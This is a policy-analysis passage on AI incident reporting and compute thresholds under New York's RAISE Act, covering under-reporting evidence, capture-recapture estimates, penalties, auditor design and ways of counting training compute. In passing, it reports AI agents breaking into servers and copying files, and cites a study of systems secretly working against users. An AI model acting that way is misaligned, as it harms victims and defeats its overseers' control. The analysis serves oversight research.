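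Most of the people who failed to report adverse drug reactions were doctors and other health workers with no product to defend. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Elena Lopez-Gonzalez, Maria Herdeiro and Adolfo Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of their reasons. The belief that only severe reactions needed reporting appeared in 95 per cent of the studies. Procrastination, lack of time and similar excuses appeared in 77 per cent, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in 72 per cent.

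The 94 per cent figure is a poor forecast for frontier AI, because the drug schemes depended on thousands of busy doctors and many of the reactions were minor or already well known. A frontier developer has security staff and lawyers whose job includes deciding what to report. But the doctors' reasons for not reporting could easily recur. An engineer who sees a model do something odd may think it isn't serious enough to report, and New York's definition often won't require a report in such cases.

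Evidence about companies is closer to the AI case. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that companies had to submit within 15 days. Roughly a tenth were late, and reports of patients' deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. Deaths may take longer to investigate, but companies may also be more reluctant to report them.

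Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. In *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (BMJ, 2025), Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million reports that the agency received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the agency received the report.

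About 71 per cent of the reports arrived on time. A further 4.5 per cent arrived between 31 and 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1 per cent arrived later than that. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Around 600,000 reports were therefore late, about 16 per cent of those with usable dates. The true share could be higher, because manufacturers supplied the starting dates. The study also couldn't count events that nobody reported.

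More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers. Large companies sell more devices and so have more events to report, which could explain part of this concentration. A company that finds a backlog may also send thousands of old reports at once. Even so, most of the lateness came from problems at a few companies. These reports were late even though the agency ran the database and the law set the deadline, so public control alone did not make companies punctual.

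That concentration applies to AI better than the percentages do. There are so few frontier developers that most of what a registry misses could come from a single company that monitors poorly or routinely asks its lawyers for reasons not to report. In the device database, researchers could see which companies were late. New York's annual report will combine and anonymise incidents, so readers may be unable to tell whether a low total reflects good safety across the industry or a failure to report by its largest company.

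## How missing and false reports are found

### Where reports get lost

A short list of incidents is reassuring only if few incidents are missing from the registry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting as a funnel, in which incidents can be lost at each stage. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and keep a record. The record then has to reach a person willing to report it, and the people who run the database have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident.

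If 80 per cent of incidents get through each of five reporting stages, only about a third reach the database (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A registry can therefore miss most incidents without a serious failure at any single stage.

If an AI agent breaks into another company's server and copies files, its developer will detect this only by checking what its agents do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. DIGIT could allow for this by asking developers what share of their agents' activity they monitor. This is not among the four items that New York requires in incident reports.

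If the victim notices first, its staff may blame a human hacker, as Alibaba's engineers at first did when their own agent was responsible. Slow harms are even harder to attribute. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

The third stage is recording. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that incident databases rely largely on public information and so usually lack an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Without these, an outsider may know that the agent copied the files but not whether an attacker had planted an instruction on a web page or the agent had planned the theft itself. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators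 on request. If the developer has already deleted the logs, an auditor can check little.

Companies then have to disclose what they know. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the filings that 328 companies made to the American securities regulator. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents for which there were filings from both before and after the event, and half of them involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. Filings covered the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news media. Most of these omissions were probably legal, since securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of a narrow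 reporting rule than about dishonesty.

Finally, someone has to enter the incident in the database. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to group news articles into incidents, but only within a four-day window, so an incident that stays in the news can be listed more than once. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database had 1,460, but some of these may be duplicates, so the counts don't show how much more complete it is.

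News coverage also determines which incidents enter a registry. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that secretly work against their users' wishes, points out that journalists favour novel and emotive stories with measurable harm. Technical incidents that kill nobody, the kind New York's deception clause is meant to catch, are therefore likely to be missing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a database of public reports about AI agents, adds that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. Ranking developers by their number of entries would therefore penalise those that are more open about incidents.

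Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where news reports can be compared with compulsory ones. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's records from 2019 to early 2025 with the AI Incident Database. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents a month and none in 54 per cent of the months. Definitions explain part of this gap, because the state counts minor bumps that harm nobody.

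The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. This is more worrying than the size of the gap, because there was no stable ratio with which to correct the counts. If journalists reliably reported one collision in ten, researchers could multiply by ten. However, the database's counts are so small that they vary considerably by chance, which would weaken the correlation even if journalists were consistent.

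### Estimating what both lists miss

When two lists are incomplete, their overlap gives a clue to how much is on neither. Ecologists use this method to count fish: they mark a first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of entries on both.

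Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year and outsiders report 30, with 12 on both lists. Outsiders found 12 of the developers' 40, or 30 per cent. If they also found 30 per cent of all incidents, there were 100 in total, and developers reported 40 per cent of them. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so 42 would be on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails because a spectacular incident attracts journalists and leaves the developer little choice but to report it, while a less noticeable one may go unreported. The table shows an example where the lists look exactly as they would if the assumption held, but the true total is 184.

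| | True number | Developers report | Outsiders report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous incidents | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Quiet incidents | 168 | 28 | 18 | 3 |
| All | 184 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100 because the famous incidents inflate the overlap. This implies that developers have reported 40 per cent of incidents, when the true share is 22 per cent. An analyst who can sort the reports into famous and quiet incidents can apply the formula to each group separately and get the right total of 184, since 12 × 12 / 9 is 16 and 28 × 18 / 3 is 168. Sorting cannot recover incidents that had no chance of reaching either list, for example because the developer never read the logs and the victim never noticed. Adding a hundred such incidents to the table would not change any of the figures for reports.

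Copying between lists causes the same error. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on a merged database of aircraft accidents, explains why its compilers dropped a plan to estimate missing accidents from the overlap between lists. They had already fed both of the world's main compilations into their own database, so the overlap would have reflected their own data processing. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would be similarly unreliable because both draw on much the same news.

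DIGIT will have two lists, since members of the public can report incidents too, but some of them may only repeat what a developer has announced. If ten of the 30 outside reports were copies, removing them would leave 20 independent reports and an overlap of two, and the estimate would rise from 100 to 400. DIGIT should therefore ask members of the public how they learned of an incident. The estimate can also be too high, because people may not report what a developer has already disclosed, which makes the overlap too small.

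The method is also less reliable when there are few reports. Even if the lists were independent, chance would leave the total in the first example uncertain, anywhere from roughly 65 to 130. New York's narrow definition may produce only a handful of reports a year. If developers filed four reports, outsiders filed three and none overlapped, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. The method would work better on a broad collection of near misses, but even then DIGIT should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

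### Whether New York's penalties deter silence

An estimate of missing incidents does not reveal who hid them. To discourage firms from hiding them, the expected penalty has to exceed what the firm gains:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from silence

A firm's gain from not reporting is what it saves, minus any trust it can expect to lose if the incident comes out anyway. The next table shows how likely detection must be for New York's maximum penalties to outweigh different gains. It assumes that the Attorney General sues whenever an unreported incident comes to light and that the court always imposes the maximum, so it overstates how strongly the law deters firms from hiding incidents.

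| Gain from silence | Detection needed, first violation ($1m) | Detection needed, later violation ($3m) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 3% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 17% |
| $1m | 100% | 33% |
| $5m | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

If one in five hidden incidents were discovered, the penalty for a first violation would deter only firms that gained less than $200,000 from hiding an incident. For a company with billions in revenue, hiding a single embarrassing incident could easily be worth more than that.

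The law may work better against habitual concealment. Suppose a developer hides ten incidents, gains $500,000 from each, and faces a 20 per cent chance that all ten are discovered together. If the court counts one first violation and nine subsequent ones, the maximum penalty is $28 million, or $5.6 million in expectation, slightly more than the $5 million gain. But a court might treat a violation as "subsequent" only if the firm has already been penalised once. The maximum for ten first violations would be $10 million, or $2 million in expectation, which is less than the developer gains by hiding them.

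The $1,000 daily charge applies to missing or false disclosure statements, not to unreported incidents. The state can impose it only after notice and a hearing, according to the National Law Review. Developers renew these statements every two years. If a developer gave a false list of owners and the state counted every day of those two years, the charge would be $730,000. If the state counted only from the notice and the developer corrected the list a week later, the charge would be $7,000. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected charge would be $73,000 in the first case and $700 in the second.

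DIGIT cannot raise these maximums because they are set by statute, but it can make detection more likely by checking what developers submit. The most useful evidence on how to organise such checks comes from factories in India.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sends the results to the state's pollution board. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

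Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random for new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
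- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

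The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of these plants to see how honestly auditors reported under it. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

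The back-checks ruled out an innocent cause for this bunching, such as plants saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of ordinary readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Some cheating continued, with auditors under the new rules putting 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

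About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new rules were lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

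Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The board mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest audit. The proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

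The trial cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Reported pollution at these plants did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argued that the parts depended on one another. A plant could still shop for a lenient auditor if there were a central pool but no random assignment. If fees rose without back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money, or share it with the plant, and go on inventing numbers.

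### What a levy reproduces

A levy reproduces only the central pool from the package. Research funds filled that pool in the trial, whereas a levy takes the money from the regulated firms. This difference is probably minor as long as no firm can withhold payment from an auditor it dislikes. According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted a similar arrangement statewide in 2015, in which plants pay a fixed fee and software assigns auditors at random.

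New York's levy pays for officials who read what developers send them, but not yet for auditors. The officials cannot tell that a report is false just by reading it. The trial is therefore no evidence that a levy alone will make developers' reports more honest. It does suggest that a levy could do so if the money paid for auditors and the state assigned them and checked their work.

The result will not carry over exactly to AI. Repeated measurements of sulphur dioxide should give much the same answer, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model deceived its developer. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations could audit a frontier developer. Random assignment among three or four auditors, some with conflicts of interest, would give less protection, though developers would still lose the power to choose their auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggested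 longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as AI auditors surely would.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need an auditor until 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results.

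| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Gujarat trial | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Fee | Negotiated | Flat, later with a bonus for accuracy | Negotiated, but independent of the result |
| Back-checks | None routinely | 20 per cent of readings | None required |

Except on the fee, Illinois is closer to the system that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. Under the payment rule, a developer can't refuse to pay for an unfavorable report, but it can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois also has a levy, which covers the state's cost of administering the act, but each developer pays its own auditor separately.

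The audit may also miss the incidents most important to a registry, those that a developer failed to report. The act requires an audit only of the section on safety frameworks and related publications, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the act's obligations. Because a framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, an auditor can examine that process, but nothing obliges the auditor to search the logs for unreported incidents.

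Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, although a developer may make them read on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the audit report and sends the same version to the state. Within the law's limits, the developer's judgement about trade secrets or security can therefore determine what officials read. An amendment that gave the state the full report in confidence would place little burden on developers.

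*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York initially passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but that it disappeared during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". This account fits the other testimony that companies softened the act, but it too comes without a document showing who asked for the change.

If New York's legislators restored the audits, the levy could pay for them. Suppose an audit cost $1 million, which is only a guess, and the state audited six developers. If a second team repeated a random fifth of the work, the total would rise from $6 million to about $7.2 million. This total would equal most of DIGIT's first budget but be small for companies of this size. For the back-checks, the second team could take a random sample of an agent's logs, decide for itself which events were reportable,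 and compare its answers with the first auditor's and the developer's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 some developers went further than the law requires and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

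These evaluators are better placed to find missing incidents than an auditor who visits once a year, because they can see how staff handle a strange log entry before lawyers have reviewed it. Their right to publish also matters a great deal, because if a developer could block their reports, they would effectively be its consultants.

But the companies still decide whom to admit, and OpenAI also negotiates the scope. An evaluator who publishes damaging findings may get a narrower agreement next time, or none. The developers least willing to report incidents are also the least likely to invite outside evaluators. A state could reduce these problems by requiring access for a fixed term and having someone other than the developer review disputed redactions.

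### Employees who report

Employees can reveal incidents that a company has detected, recorded and decided not to disclose. Suppose ten people know about one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is about 40 per cent. Colleagues who fear the same manager won't decide independently, but protection from retaliation could make all of them more likely to report.

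New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The Illinois act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the state's emergency-management agency, its Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

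An employee is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Illinois defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as New York. That definition probably excludes an intrusion like the Medicare breach, so an engineer who revealed one might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A narrow definition of an incident reduces what firms must report and weakens protection for employees who report what firms do not.

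### The evaluation centre at Binghamton

New York does not require audits, but it has the new evaluation centre at Binghamton University. The centre's $55 million is more than five times DIGIT's first annual budget, though it may have to last for many years. The Paypers' report on the launch does not name the donors.

How far the Gujarat result applies to the centre depends on who its donors are. Research funders paid for the trial, and no plant could reduce that funding after a bad audit. Donors with no stake in AI developers would give the centre similar independence. But any donor can stop giving, so the levy would be a safer source of money for the centre's regular work on the act, with donations paying for buildings and general research.

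The centre's planned work on safety frameworks will not by itself find missing incidents, because a framework describes what a developer intends to do, and a developer with an excellent one could still leave half its incidents unreported. The centre would be more useful to the registry if its staff back-checked samples of developers' logs. They would need a right to see those logs, which New York's legislators would probably have to create.

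## How training compute is counted, reported and checked

A developer can erase most traces of an incident by deleting a few logs, but a large training run leaves more evidence because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and somebody has to sell the chips, build the data centre and supply the electricity. Governments have so far made little use of this evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the rules in the EU and the United States and the voluntary arrangements in Britain all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical means of checking a total or finding a run that a developer had left out.

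### Two ways to count

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than New York's threshold of 10^26.

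Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. If the model in this example had 5 × 10^12 parameters in total, using that number would make the answer five times too high.

The other method counts machines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

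C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the most operations each could perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 50,000 of them ran for 70 days at 40 per cent of their maximum, the total would again be about 1.2 × 10^26.

U is the weak point, because if the developer put it at 33 per cent, the total would be 0.99 × 10^26, just below New York's threshold. An official with both estimates would notice the discrepancy, so a registry should ask for both, along with the inputs to each.

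In one of the Commission's own examples, the estimates from chip-hours and from 6 × P × D appear to differ about tenfold. In its guidelines, the Commission takes 370,000 chip-hours from the documentation of an unnamed model with a billion parameters, assumes a U of 50 per cent and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The description appears to match Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. For that model, 6 × P × D gives only about a tenth as many operations. If the match is right, the chips probably either achieved far less than 50 per cent or spent much of their time on work the formula doesn't count.

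### How reinforcement learning can cross the line

After the main training run, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. The model attempts problems, and software or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a developer has spent 0.9 × 10^26 operations on a model with 10^12 active parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts at about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, which adds 0.08 × 10^26. The developer trains on the most useful quarter, 1 trillion tokens, at 6 × 10^12 operations per token, which adds 0.06 × 10^26. The total is 1.04 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in New York's act. If the developer left out the operations used to generate the attempts, the total would be 0.96 × 10^26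 and the act would not apply.

The act's count includes compute used for reinforcement learning. This most naturally covers the compute used to generate the model's attempts, since it cannot learn without them, but the act does not state this explicitly. The Commission is explicit about synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning would apply to discarded attempts in reinforcement learning.

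Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that later training could push a model over the compute threshold even if the original run did not. The legal position is less clear when two companies train the model. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and another adds 0.2 × 10^26. The finished model exceeds the threshold of 10^26. But New York defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing power "the person has used", and neither company has used 10^26 operations. A lawyer could argue that this frontier model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to report its incidents.

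In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The second company in the example would not take on these duties, but the first would already have duties because the EU's compute threshold for models with systemic risk is a tenth of New York's.

### What a developer can leave out

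The next table shows one invented project, with the treatment of each part under the EU guidelines.

| Part of the project | Operations (× 10^26) | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 0.90 | Count |
| Training on selected attempts | 0.06 | Count |
| Writing the attempts, including discarded ones | 0.08 | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.05 | Count |
| Failed experiments whose results were discarded | 0.12 | Leave out |
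| Training a larger "teacher" model | 0.60 | Leave out |

The EU total is 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that counted only the main run and the training on attempts would report 0.96 × 10^26, and one that counted everything would report 1.81 × 10^26.

The Commission leaves out failed experiments because they improve the model only through what the staff learn from them. Without this exclusion, a company would have to divide its whole research budget among its models. But a developer has to decide which runs failed. If it abandons a run halfway and starts again from scratch, it can leave the abandoned run out, but if it starts the next run from the half-trained weights, it should count the compute that produced them. To check this, a registry would need a record of which weights each run started from.

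In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The compute that trained the teacher does not count towards the student's total, so a distilled model can be nearly as capable as a frontier model while staying well below the threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act dealt with this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley notes that the 2026 amendments dropped that rule.

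A developer might also shrink the total by counting an operation on 8-bit numbers as half an operation. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and an H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The European Commission rules out this discount by counting all operations equally, and New York's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" doesn't allow for one either. Developers can still easily underreport by mistake, because entering the chip's 16-bit maximum in the hardware formula for a run that used 8-bit numbers gives about half the true figure.

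Finally, the Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A true total of 1.2 × 10^26 could therefore be reported as 0.92 × 10^26. Some margin is reasonable for estimates made before training ends, but afterwards the developer has records of the run and should be able to give a much more accurate figure. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, contains a breakdown by the EU's hardware method, with a separate count for the 32 chips that ran a scoring model during each stage of reinforcement learning. A state could ask every developer for a similar breakdown.

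These choices matter for companies near the threshold, and the number of such companies changes as compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time for frontier training at about six months, and a company that kept pace would go from a tenth of the threshold to the threshold in about 20 months. None of the choices would take the largest developers below the threshold, since a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model on any of these counts. But they would matter for every company if the state used compute to divide its levy.

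A perfect count of training compute would still omit the compute a model uses after training. Many models now answer better when they can reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime was based on training compute and that none imposed a duty related to inference, the running of a finished model. Two models with identical registry entries could therefore perform very differently if one used a hundred times as much compute for each answer.

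### What New York and the EU collect

The act does not itself require developers to disclose their training compute. The National Law Review's guide, written after the registration portal opened, describes the filings without mentioning a compute figure, so DIGIT probably has not used its power to ask for one. The state may therefore have to take developers' word on compute, although Governor Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word" when she announced the portal and the Binghamton centre, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026).

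A company that decides it is below the threshold files nothing, so DIGIT never sees the calculation behind that decision. The registry therefore omits the companies whose figures most need checking. DIGIT's power to demand information in a disclosure statement may not help, because only large frontier developers have to file one. Requiring companies above, say, half the threshold to file would solve this, but DIGIT would probably need new legislation to do so.

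New York legislators have proposed identifying such companies by their spending instead. Their bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Spending is a cruder measure of what a model can do, but auditors already know how to check invoices and accounts. If a company spent that much and reported little compute, auditors would have reason to question its report.

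In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, which the Commission can accept or reject. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources and energy they used, though some open-source developers below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt. They send this documentation to the EU's AI Office only on request. The Commission says developers send documents through a secure platform called EU SEND.

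The EU is better placed than New York to check a developer's compute figure. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it still starts from the developer's own estimate, and its guidelines on how to estimate compute are not legally binding. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

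### The American rule proposed in 2024

The federal government came close to collecting more than either of them. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to obtain reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have had to say whether they planned to train such a model in the next six months, and then answer questions about safety tests and the security of their model weights. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

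The proposal also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or about as many as 100,000 H100s. An inspector can visit a cluster and count its chips, which is easier than reconstructing a finished training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) likewise recommends that governments register large clusters alongside any rules on models.

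President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the bureau had finalised the rule, and the rule never took effect. It didn't need a levy, and had none, because reading reports from 15 companies is cheap. But it depended on a presidential order, which the next president could cancel. Repealing New York's act would require a vote of the legislature.

### Energy reports from data centres

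The EU also has a registry of data centres under its Energy Efficiency Directive. Since 2024, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their electricity and water use, floor area, waste heat and other figures to it each year. The registry is meant to help save energy and does not record what the computers do.

In the first round, operators reported on little more than a third of the data centres that the Commission's consultants believed the rule covered. Part of the shortfall was probably temporary, because several governments were late in writing the directive into national law. The consultants also had to estimate the number of data centres, because nobody had a full list. Even so, a legal duty to report was not enough to get most data centres into the database in its first year, although they are large buildings with grid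 connections and should be among the easiest things in the economy to register.

H.R. 9183, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers data-centre reporting. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Energy figures are a useful complement to compute reports because energy companies also meter the electricity and have no stake in an AI developer's legal status. But an annual total for a site that also runs email and video services is little help in estimating the compute used to train any one model.

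### Proposals for model registries

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued that governments needed basic, confidential information about large models before they could regulate them sensibly. Hadfield developed the idea with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng in *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposed that developers report each model's architecture, size, training data and compute. The paper noted that governments routinely collect comparable facts in other high-impact industries.

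New York's portal registers companies. A registry of models would have an entry for each system and could record that one was distilled from another or built on another's weights. This would solve the problem of student and teacher models, and of open models that a second company trains further, because officials could see all the related models and decide how to treat them as a group, regardless of how much compute the newest one used.

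Developers object that the entries would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. A list of model sizes, data sources and compute totals would show roughly how the leading companies spend their money. That is a good reason to collect few details and store them carefully. Others worry that registration would turn into licensing, because officials could hold up a model's release by delaying its entry. A legislature could prevent this by making registration take effect as soon as the developer files.

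Setting the compute threshold for registration is a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, which are much stricter than a registry. Only four give a compute limit above which training would be banned, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Registration has lower stakes than a ban, so a state can set a low threshold and accept that many entries will be of little interest.

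### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which therefore hold a second record of each training run. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify their largest AI customers and report them to the government, much as banks report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) added that a provider can learn a good deal from how many chips a customer uses and for how long, without reading the customer's code or data.

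In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. It did not finalise the rule before Biden left office. The rule would not have covered American developers.

Cloud reporting is attractive because providers charge by the hour and so normally have no reason to understate how much computing a customer uses. A customer that wanted a smaller record would have to rent less computing. The main objections concern privacy and competition. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to AI companies and also sell AI models, and a customer may not want them to examine its work more closely than billing requires. Strict rules could also send some customers to providers in other countries. A company that rents from several providers will have a partial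 record at each, so the reports are useful only if one office adds them up.

A cloud provider also can't report on a developer that uses its own data centres, as several of the largest developers do. A state would have to use other records for those developers.

### What physical traces can confirm

The training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations described above used 50,000 chips for 70 days, or about 84 million chip-hours. The table assumes that each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour.

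| Trace | What this run leaves | What it can confirm | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 50,000 chips | The most the buyer could have computed | Whether the chips were running |
| Cloud bill | 84 million chip-hours, about $170 million | How many chips a customer had, and for how long | Whether they were training a model or answering users |
| Electricity | About 118 gigawatt-hours | That the chips were busy | How many operations they did |
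| Satellite images | A site that can draw about 70 megawatts | That the site exists, its rough size and when it opened | Who used it and for what |

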